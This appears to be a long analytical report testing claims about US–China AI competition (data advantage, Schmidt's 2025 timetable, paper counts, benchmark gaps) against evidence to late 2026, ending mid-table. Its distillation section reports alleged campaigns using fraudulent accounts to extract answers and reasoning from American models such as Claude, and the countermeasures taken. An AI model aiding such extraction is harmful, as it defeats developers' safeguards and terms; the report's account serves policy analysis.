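# Popular claims about AI geopolitics, tested against later evidence

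## Which claims are tested here, and what makes a test fair?

The geopolitics of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how AI shifts power between states. Officials, company heads and authors have made confident claims about it, most of them since 2017. These include claims that the country with the most data would win, that China would overtake the United States by 2025, that AI has a single winner, that cutting off advanced chips would stop China, and that Chinese network equipment would spread Chinese surveillance. Several shaped laws and budgets, and most are now old enough to compare with events up to December 2026. The comparison needs rules because a reader who knows the outcome can make almost any old forecast look foolish or prophetic.

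### From a board game to a national plan

Go, an ancient Chinese board game, has more possible positions than the known universe has atoms. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's British company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017, at Wuzhen in China, it beat Ke Jie, then the best player in the world, by three games to none. Quartz noted that in 2014 people had still expected such a win to take another decade. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor and former AI researcher, wrote in his best-seller *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the 2016 games, and he called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957, which alarmed the United States. The US government then founded its space agency, NASA, and spent heavily on science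 teaching.

There is decent evidence that Lee Sedol's defeat shocked China. Within months, a command centre of China's Central Military Commission published an argument that the result showed AI's "enormous potential" in combat command, according to *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The claim that the shock produced China's national AI plan of July 2017 is weaker. Its early source was two professors who had advised the government on AI and were quoted anonymously in the *New York Times*. The plan also had other possible prompts. The Obama administration had published three reports on AI in late 2016, as Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) recalled, and the Chinese drafters wrote near the top of their plan that the major developed countries were bringing out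 AI strategies of their own. They finished the text about six weeks after Ke Jie's last game, which is very little time for such a broad document, so the 2016 match is the likelier influence. The 2016 match also had the mass audience, since Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's match, according to Axios (2017). A later paper from Harvard's Belfer Center repeated the Sputnik comparison as settled fact, but the comparison only partly held up. AlphaGo did jolt China, but it was probably one of several causes of the plan.

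The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's goals were for China's AI to be in step with the advanced countries by 2020, for some of its technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The drafters acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Some of the translators warned against treating the plan as a bid for world domination. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers likened the plan to a Santa's list, with little on how to reach the goals beyond spending money, and stressed that the Chinese side cared most about problems at home, such as health costs in an ageing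 country and traffic in the big cities.

Six weeks later, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a science lesson and told pupils that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In a less quoted part of his remarks, reported by Meyer (2017) in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, Putin also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it led. The famous sentence is too vague to test as a forecast because Putin gave no date, no measure of leadership and no account of how leading in AI would lead to ruling the world.

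Americans reacted to the Chinese plan over several years. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, warned a Washington audience about it. In December Gregory Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, called China's ambitions the first credible threat to American technological supremacy since the Soviet Union. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021). In February 2019 President Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Schmidt chaired the commission, which published its 756-page final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*,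 Schmidt and Robert Work told the country that it was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and asked for $40 billion for federal AI research. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a less flattering history of the same years, in which executives invoked China when they wanted defence contracts or lighter regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. A claim can be true even if it is useful to the person making it, but that usefulness helps explain why some claims spread so widely with so little evidence.

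### What goes into an AI model

Many of the disputed claims are about what goes into building an AI model. A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, where training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct solution. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier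 models.

Data are the examples a model learns from, such as text, code, images and recordings. Data for one task don't necessarily help with another. The 2019 CNAS report gives the example of a large store of health records, which doesn't help anyone build a driverless car. Developers can also generate data, for example by having a Go program play millions of games against itself, and then computing power becomes the limit.

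Developers use computing power, which the industry calls compute, both to train models and to run them for customers. Specialised chips supply most of it. In 2019 the American company Nvidia designed most chips of the leading type and the Taiwanese company TSMC made them, so a government could hope to control compute by restricting chips at a border.

Weights are much harder to control that way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Nobody can recall the weights after publication. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers and sells access.

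### Which claims qualify

This report tests claims that people repeated in official reports, best-selling books, major speeches or legislation. It selects claims for their influence, however carefully they were made, so it leaves out even brilliant forecasts that appeared only in obscure journals.

So the sample is not random, and its failure rate does not apply to strategic forecasts in general. Suppose analysts make 80 cautious forecasts, of which 60 come true, and 20 dramatic ones, of which 5 come true. The overall failure rate is 35 per cent, but if speechwriters repeat only the dramatic forecasts, anyone who checks the speeches will find a failure rate of 75 per cent. The sample could also understate the overall failure rate, if officials mostly repeat claims with good evidence behind them. Nobody can tell from the famous claims alone which way the sample is skewed, so researchers who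 study forecasting score every answer to a set of questions fixed in advance.

### Four parts, five verdicts

Claims about AI and power usually combine several assertions, and one can be right while another is wrong. It helps to separate four parts: the fact asserted, its date or size, the explanation of why it should happen, and the conclusion about what a government should do.

Before any results were in, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, who translated the Chinese plan, gave a good reason to test predicted outcomes separately from their supposed causes. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but thought private firms might get there without much help from the plan. If so, someone who predicted that Beijing's planning would bring Chinese success will be right about the outcome but wrong about its cause. That difference matters a good deal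 to any government thinking of copying the plan.

Each part gets one of five verdicts. It held up if events match it as originally worded. It partly held up if events support only a narrower or weaker version. It failed if events contradict it. It is too early to judge if its date has not arrived, and too vague to test if no possible evidence could settle it. A strategic conclusion is advice, which cannot come true, so the test is whether it follows from the other three parts and what happened when governments acted on it.

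### Schmidt's timetable, taken apart

The best-known forecast of 2017 shows why the exact words matter. In CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt summarises the Chinese plan from memory. When an audience member later asks how China and the United States will compare in five years, he gives his own, milder forecast.

| Year | The plan, in DigiChina's translation | Schmidt's summary of the plan | Schmidt's own forecast |
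| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Overall technology and application in step with advanced levels; core industry above 150 billion yuan | China "will have caught up" | The US still ahead |
| 2022 | No goal | No goal | The two "at the same level, possibly" |
| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" world-leading; core industry above 400 billion yuan | China "better than us" | None given |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | China dominates the AI industries | None given |

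The plan's goal for 2025 covered only some technologies, but Schmidt left out that limit when he summarized it. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* then presented the summary as Schmidt's own prediction in its headline, though the article quoted the milder forecast. A month later, Allen also wrote that China had promised to lead the world by 2025. Anyone checking whether "Schmidt's forecast" came true has to choose between three different claims.

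The strongest version of the claim, and the one people remember, is Schmidt's forecast that China would be better than the United States at AI by 2025. It didn't specify what "better" covered or how large the lead would be. Schmidt gave two reasons. China had a published government strategy and programmers who won many of the top places in international coding contests, while the United States was cutting research funding and keeping out gifted scientists, Iranians among them, through its immigration rules. Schmidt concluded that the United States needed a national strategy, more money for basic research and more open immigration. Schmidt also compared the moment to Sputnik, so within a few months people were applying the same analogy to both countries. The forecast's outcome is complicated, but *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) still placed the United States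 ahead in September 2026, with China catching up fast.

### How a test goes wrong

Hindsight distorts these tests the most, because it changes what the words seem to mean. When Schmidt spoke, no chatbot of the present kind existed, and the talk was about computer vision, medical data, traffic and a Go program. It would be unfair to settle "better than us" purely by ranking today's language models. A fair test covers the kinds of AI that people had in view at the time as well as the kind that later mattered most. It also separates whether the claim came true from whether the evidence at the time justified the confidence, because a claim can come true by luck.

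Vague wording can also let both sides declare victory on the same evidence. The plan's goal for 2020 was to reach the "first echelon" internationally. According to the 2019 CNAS report, China's leaders already thought they were there by mid-2018. A study from Tsinghua University in Beijing gave them grounds, ranking China first in AI papers, patents and venture investment. But the same study ranked China eighth in top AI talent, with 977 such people against 5,518 in the United States. The plan did not specify which measure defined the first echelon. When a claim comes without a measure, the fair approach is to try several reasonable ones, and to call the claim too vague if the answer depends entirely on the choice.

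Warnings are harder still to test, because the people who give them usually hope to be wrong. Allen wrote that Chinese dominance was likely "in the absence of a massive shift in U.S. policy". The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* said China could take the lead within a decade "if current trends do not change". American policy did then change, in part because of these warnings. If China never takes the lead, the warnings may have been wrong from the start or they may have worked, and the outcome alone can't show which. Other evidence sometimes can, such as whether the feared trend was visible before the government responded, whether the response was large and early enough to change it, and whether the remedy matched the advice. Schmidt asked in 2017 for research money and visas, but the most forceful American measure was the chip restrictions of 2022, so if those slowed China they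 don't vindicate the 2017 diagnosis. The commission had by then asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, so it has a better claim to the credit. Where no evidence separates a warning that worked from one that was wrong, the verdict has to be "too vague to test", however precise the wording, because otherwise a warning could be counted as right whatever happened.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, fears that talk of a race for decisive advantage could push two governments into a contest that neither had started. If a forecast of rivalry comes true this way, it is right about the outcome, but its explanation of the cause still needs to be checked.

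The Chinese goals for 2030 and the commission's 2021 warning, which runs to 2031, cannot be settled yet. Progress so far can only make them look more or less likely to come true. The deadlines for the 2020 and 2025 goals have passed, so those goals can be judged.

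## Did China's data give it a decisive advantage?

In *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known argument that China would catch up with the United States, which was that data would decide the contest and China had the most of it. His argument was wrong for the language models that now lead the field and partly right for face recognition. It is too early to tell whether it holds for robots.

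Lee argued that the hard discovery was over. By about 2012, researchers had shown that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, worked far better than older methods, and had published how to do it. Lee thought later gains would come from applying the method to loans, shopping, medical diagnosis and driving, and that a country with many competent engineers could do this as well as a country with a few brilliant ones. In a passage that reappears in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), Lee wrote that a successful algorithm needs big data, computing power and engineers who are strong but "not necessarily elite". Past some threshold of computing power and talent, he added, the quantity of data determines how good the algorithm gets. On this view, since everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most data.

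Lee then argued that China had the most data. It had more internet users than any other country, and they paid for almost everything by phone, so Chinese companies recorded what people did offline as well as online. The companies also collected data by running meal deliveries and bicycle fleets themselves, and Lee thought Chinese users objected less than Americans to handing their data over. In the book, he wrote that data is the new oil and "China is the new Saudi Arabia". *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports that Lee told a forum that September that China had dozens of times as much data as the United States on mobile payments, meal delivery and shared bicycles. He forecast that the two countries would be level in AI technology within five years.

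In 2019 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who writes on great-power rivalry, cited China's population and pool of data in arguing that China might be beating America to AI supremacy. A South China Morning Post article from the same year, *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage*, opened with the line "data is the new oil and China is the new Opec" but went on to report reasons for doubt.

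### Why data is not like oil

Data collected for one task often don't help with another, unlike oil, which will run almost any engine once refined. In *Messier than Oil* (2020), researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that comparing two countries' total data tells you very little. They said an advantage depends on how soon a country has stored, cleaned and labelled the data for a particular application. Labelling is often the expensive part, because a person has to mark the tumour in each scan or the pedestrian in each photograph. The researchers focused mainly on weapons and thought China's commercial data would bring little military advantage, because armed forces need data from the environments they fight in.

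Data also lose value at very different speeds. Preston McAfee, a former chief economist of Yahoo and Microsoft, pointed out in his *Review of AI Superpowers* that a fifty-year-old photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is nearly as useful for training as a new one, while the record of someone's search for a pickup truck is worthless a year later. McAfee agreed with Lee about web search, where people constantly look for new things and the company with the most queries learns about them first. He doubted that data were the main constraint on classifying photographs or answering customers' complaints.

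McAfee also pointed out an apparent contradiction in Lee's argument. Lee said American internet companies failed in China because the market was so unusual that only local firms could serve it. But if Chinese customers are that unusual, data about them will be nearly useless for serving anyone else.

In 2019 Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, compared the two countries' data on five dimensions. According to the South China Morning Post, he judged them tied on quantity, with China ahead on depth and access and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. Google and Facebook had users in most of the world's languages, whereas nearly all of WeChat's billion users were Chinese. Diversity matters because a face recognition system trained only on Chinese faces may be less accurate on other people's.

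Sheehan, McAfee and the CSET researchers all made these objections within about two years of the book's publication, so the evidence available at the time didn't justify the confidence with which people repeated the slogan. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, complained that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was helping opponents of privacy law in the United States, who could say that any limit on collecting data would let China win. That argument depends on the claim that the total quantity of data decides who leads.

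### What four times the data buys

China has about four times as many people as the United States. If that gave it four times as much useful training data, which is a generous assumption for Lee's argument, how much better would its models be?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model improves as it gets bigger and sees more text. They counted text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. When the model is large and data are the bottleneck, they found that the loss L depends on the number of tokens D in this way:

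L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

D_c is a constant, so it cancels out when you compare two datasets. Multiplying the data by four multiplies the loss by 4^−0.095, or about 0.88, a reduction of about 12 per cent. Thirty times the data, roughly the ratio Lee claimed for payments and meal delivery, reduces the loss by 28 per cent. Halving the loss would take nearly 1,500 times the data.

A 12 per cent lower loss doesn't mean a model is 12 per cent more capable, and a small fall in loss can noticeably improve what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues also measured English web text, in datasets of at most 23 billion tokens, so the exponent for payment records or faces could be quite different. Nor does the law show that data matter less than compute, because returns to compute diminish even faster. By their figures, four times the compute cuts the loss by about 7 per cent. Lee's argument still has a problem,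 because a fourfold advantage in any single input is worth rather little, and a company can raise its computing budget a hundredfold while a population stays roughly the same size.

Training on more data also takes more compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and give it only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and data should instead grow in equal proportion. They traced the earlier error partly to how Kaplan's team had set its training schedules. To test their finding, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, using the same amount of compute.

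This slightly supports Lee's claim, since it means that most developers in 2022 were training their models on too little data. But training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A developer with four times the data should build a model four times as big, which takes sixteen times the compute to train. Keeping the model the same size still takes four times the compute and gets less out of the data. Developers short of chips, as Chinese developers were after 2022, therefore can't make full use of more text.

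### The text everyone could get

Developers trained language models mostly on text from the public internet, along with books and computer code, all of which a company in California could collect about as easily as one in Hangzhou. The records inside Chinese payment and delivery apps were of little use for training them.

The companies that did best weren't the ones with the most users. OpenAI had no search engine, shop or social network when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google, which had far more data about people, spent the following year catching up. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is a start-up founded in 2023. Neither had nearly as many consumer records as Tencent or Alibaba. DeepSeek reported training V3, its December 2024 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly the same amount as the roughly 15 trillion Meta reported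 for its largest Llama 3 model that year. DeepSeek was under American chip restrictions, while Meta was not.

So Lee's explanation failed for frontier language models. In 2018, though, Lee was writing mainly about advertising, lending, shopping, cameras and cars.

### Police cameras and face recognition

Face recognition is the fairest test of Lee's idea. The software needs enormous numbers of images, and Lee expected China's lead to be widest in "perception AI," or machines that see and hear.

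The best evidence comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which matched 7,837 Chinese companies that made face recognition software to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A company that works for a city's police usually gets to train its software on police video, and some police forces have many more cameras than others. The paper classed a contract as data-rich if the local area had more newly bought high-resolution cameras per resident than the median area, and data-scarce if it had fewer. It then counted each company's new software before and after its first police contract, and checked whether the increase was larger for companies with data-rich contracts. Any police contract brings money, reputation and government connections, so a larger increase among companies with data-rich contracts would suggest that the data helped.

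After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, equal to 20.2 per cent of their output before the contract. They had also released about 2.9 more government products, or 51.9 per cent. The standard error on the commercial figure implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The two groups had released software at similar rates before their contracts, which makes it less likely that the police had picked companies that were already growing faster.

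The study has weaknesses. Data-rich contracts tended to go to older and better-funded companies, though the economists found no sign that this explained the result. They counted products and didn't measure how well the software recognised faces. The neural network they used to sort the products by type of customer had a median accuracy of only 72 per cent.

The larger problem is that people took the result as evidence of an advantage over democracies. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* said that states like China may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" in face recognition. But Beraja and colleagues showed that more government video leads to more software by comparing Chinese companies only with each other, so their estimate doesn't show which country is ahead or by how much. The result also doesn't extend easily to other industries. China's former premier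 Li Keqiang said that government agencies held 80 per cent of the country's data, but *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* describes institutional and technical obstacles that kept agencies in other sectors from sharing theirs with companies. Lee's claim partly held up for one technology that needs a lot of data, but the helpful data came more from police cameras than from the shopping and payment apps he had emphasised.

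### Learning from American answers

The strongest evidence that some data matter a great deal is that Chinese developers collected answers from American models to improve their own.

In distillation, a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model on its answers. It's an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A strong model can also clean a dataset, write out reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). All of this replaces work that a developer would otherwise pay experts to do.

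Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one case, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen. In another, Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI's models in 2025 to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. Alibaba has as good a claim as any company to be the Saudi Aramco of Lee's comparison, but its need for foreign-language text reflects the lack of diversity that Sheehan had described six years earlier.

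In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million to operators with links to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded. These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter chip controls. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

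Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is only about 1 to 3 per cent of the text used to train DeepSeek's V3, but developers use such data at a later stage of training, which needs far less. CNAS compares the total with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples behind R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025, and concludes that even a one-third share would be larger by orders of magnitude, though these figures give a factor of 8 to 21. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than R1's dataset. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, so the case against it is much stronger on volume.

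American security agencies went further. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the evidence is inconsistent. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train V3 and R1. But those two American models came out after mid-2025, and V3 and R1 had appeared by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but they didn't write that.

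Experts also disagree about how much distillation contributed to China's progress. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and model design. The dates give the second view some support. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, SCSP shows the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", near the end of the period when the gap was closing, and the gap widened again during the year when more Chinese companies joined in. Undetected distillation before 2024 could change this picture. A clear answer would require training the same model twice, with and without the answers from American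 models, and CNAS points out that nobody outside the Chinese companies has what that experiment requires.

Distillation doesn't prove that China was short of data, either. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that its appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, so it saves compute too. But CNAS also notes that China has a weak industry for data that experts write to order, which American companies such as Scale AI sell. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found in November that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, so China was importing some of the most valuable kind of data.

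American companies and officials spent most of 2026 trying to stop the flow:

- In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The White House issued a memorandum on the subject the same month, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to punish it.
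- In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- In October members of both parties proposed federal guidance for companies on defending themselves, which Johnson covered in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic added safeguards that make Claude's reasoning harder to extract. By the middle of that month the government had still not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

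By late November the blocks, together with new limits on Chinese access to overseas data centres, were delaying the flagship model of Z.AI, one of the six companies, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If the blocks had been the only change, a later slowdown in Chinese models would have shown that distillation mattered a lot. But the chip rule arrived in the same month, so a slowdown in 2027 will have at least two possible causes.

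### Robots and factories

Lee's claim is most likely to come true in robotics. Few people have recorded physical tasks such as tightening a bolt, so developers can't simply download the data. They have to operate real machines and log the camera images, joint positions and forces. China has more of these machines than any other country, and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined. China also has workers who can guide robots by hand through thousands of repetitions, at lower wages than American companies would pay. CSET's point about usable data favours China here, because the country that first has clean records of a task can start training first.

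Most of the old objections still apply, though. Logs from a welding arm in one factory may not help a machine that packs boxes in another, and a factory owner may not want to share them with a competitor. Developers can also train robots in simulation, much as AlphaGo's successors learned by playing themselves, and then compute becomes the limit again. Chinese companies' data can also reach foreign developers. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, has published more than a million recorded robot movements for other researchers to download. Beijing is encouraging manufacturers to use distillation to put small, cheap models in factories, so even there some models may be trained on the outputs of American ones.

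It is too early to judge Lee's claim as it applies to robots and industry. Much depends on whether data from one robot can help train another. The data collected in Chinese factories could be very valuable if a model trained on many kinds of robot can quickly learn to operate a new one, but if every factory has to collect its own data, having the most factories gives China little advantage outside them.

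## Did China overtake the United States when forecasters said it would?

China did not overtake the United States in general-purpose AI by any of the dates that forecasters gave. But the gap was smaller than the several years that many Americans came to believe in after ChatGPT appeared. The best Chinese models trailed by 14 months in May 2024, about four months in January 2025 and about eight at the end of that year. By one count, they were three months behind in December 2026.

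### Schmidt's three dates

In 2017, Eric Schmidt said China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate by 2030. He was mostly relaying Beijing's own timetable, but people have repeated it as his forecast ever since, so this report assesses it.

The 2020 date partly held up. Chinese companies had caught up in face recognition, which was much of what people meant by AI in 2017. Yitu, a Shanghai start-up, came first in the US government's accuracy tests in 2018. But Chinese companies were still behind in language models. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and Huawei's nearest equivalent came out the following spring.

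The forecast that China would overtake the United States in 2025 was wrong. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Every model to take the top score since 2023 has been American. At the end of 2025, the leader was GPT-5.2 Pro, with 155.1. The best Chinese model, DeepSeek's V3.2, had 146.5, about the level OpenAI had reached in April with o3.

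China met Beijing's more modest goal for 2025, which covered only some technologies. The year's best open-weight models were Chinese. Alibaba's July version of Qwen3 scored 144.8 on Epoch's index, against 140.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best American open-weight model. China was also installing more industrial robots than all other countries combined.

His own forecast did better. Defense One quoted him as assuming that the American lead would last another five years and that China would then "catch up extremely quickly". The United States still led five years after the speech, in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The gap then shrank from 14 months to about four in the eight months after May 2024. If catching up means drawing level, China still hasn't done it, so the forecast partly held up. His explanation also partly held up. DeepSeek hired young graduates of Chinese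 universities, which fits his point about talent, but its money came from a private hedge fund, not from the national strategy he admired.

It is too early to judge the 2030 date, and someone will have to decide what "dominate the industries" means before anyone can.

### The most-cited papers

In March 2019 the Allen Institute for AI made a more careful forecast about something easier to count, highly cited AI papers. Its researchers counted the citations to more than two million papers and extended the trends. They projected that China would pass the United States in its share of the most-cited 50% of papers that year, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025.

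Forecasters were right about the direction. China leads the United States in the number of AI papers and in citations, according to the latest edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China's share of the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 per cent in 2021 to 41 per cent in 2024. At that pace, it would reach half for papers published in 2027 or 2028.

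Whether China met the 2025 date is harder to say. Researchers now publish hundreds of thousands of AI papers a year, so the top 1 per cent contains thousands of papers, a much broader group than the top 100. A 41 per cent share of the top 100 is a lead only if the American share was smaller. Papers from 2025 are also still collecting citations. The forecast partly held up, and it was the best of those that gave a date, probably because the researchers said exactly what they were counting.

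Paper counts were a poor guide to who would build the best models. By Stanford's count, American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 30, even though China led in papers. This was partly because the leading American companies had stopped publishing much of their best work. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, so one of the most important results of 2024 barely appears in paper counts.

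### "Already over"

Nicolas Chaillan made the boldest of these claims in an October 2021 interview with the *Financial Times*, just after resigning as the Pentagon's chief software officer in protest at how slowly the military adopted new technology. According to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021), he said that the race was "already over" and "a done deal", and that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years.

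Chaillan's claim about 2021 was wrong. ChatGPT came out 13 months after he made it, and five years after he made it, American companies still have the best models. It's too early to judge his forecast for 15 to 20 years out, which means 2036 to 2041, though he presented it as settled.

His evidence was weak even at the time. He called cyber defences in some government departments "kindergarten level", and he may well have been right, since he had worked there. But the Pentagon's software doesn't tell you much about OpenAI's. When he spoke, GPT-3 was 16 months old and publicly known to be the work of an American company. He could still turn out to be right on the narrower point that the American military might be slower than China's to use what American companies invent.

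### "Years behind"

After ChatGPT, the confident claim became that China was years behind. People argued that it would stay behind because it couldn't buy the best chips, its censors would never tolerate a chatbot that might say anything, and its companies were good at copying but not at inventing. The last belief was an old one, and the *Harvard Business Review* had run an article titled *Why China Can't Innovate* in 2014. Schmidt, who had warned of Chinese superiority by 2025, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead.

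China's gap on Epoch's measure was widest that month, when a Chinese model had only just beaten GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. The following months are a better test, because a lead of two or three years should take a while to disappear. The best American model in mid-May 2024 was GPT-4o, with 128.8 points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 129.1 in September, four months later. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, averaged a different set of four benchmarks and found that DeepSeek's V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December, seven months later, so the claim failed on both measures.

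Few people outside the field noticed until R1. In September 2024 OpenAI had released an early version of o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but had not published the method. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely on problems whose answers a program could check, and one experimental version learned this way without any worked examples from people.

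A week later Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in a single day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", making it at least the third event in eight years to be described that way.

R1 didn't put China ahead, though. On Epoch's index it scored 139.7, above the early o1 of September (135.8) and below the full o1 of December (142.7). It did worse on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) found that open models still hadn't matched the advance o1 had brought on that test 11 months earlier.

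The claim that China couldn't innovate failed. R1 followed an American idea, and American agencies say DeepSeek trained on American models' answers. But DeepSeek worked out and published a method that OpenAI had kept secret, which is innovation in any ordinary sense of the word. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, also credits DeepSeek with moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. The narrower claim that an American company has been first to each new level of general capability still holds.

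After R1 many people went too far the other way and decided that China had caught up. In fact the gap widened during 2025.

### Six measurements, six answers

There are now several serious attempts to measure the gap. Besides Epoch and Stanford, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, has evaluated Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model released in June. Epoch AI and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka have also compared open-weight models with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when closed models had first reached the scores of today's best open ones.

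| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
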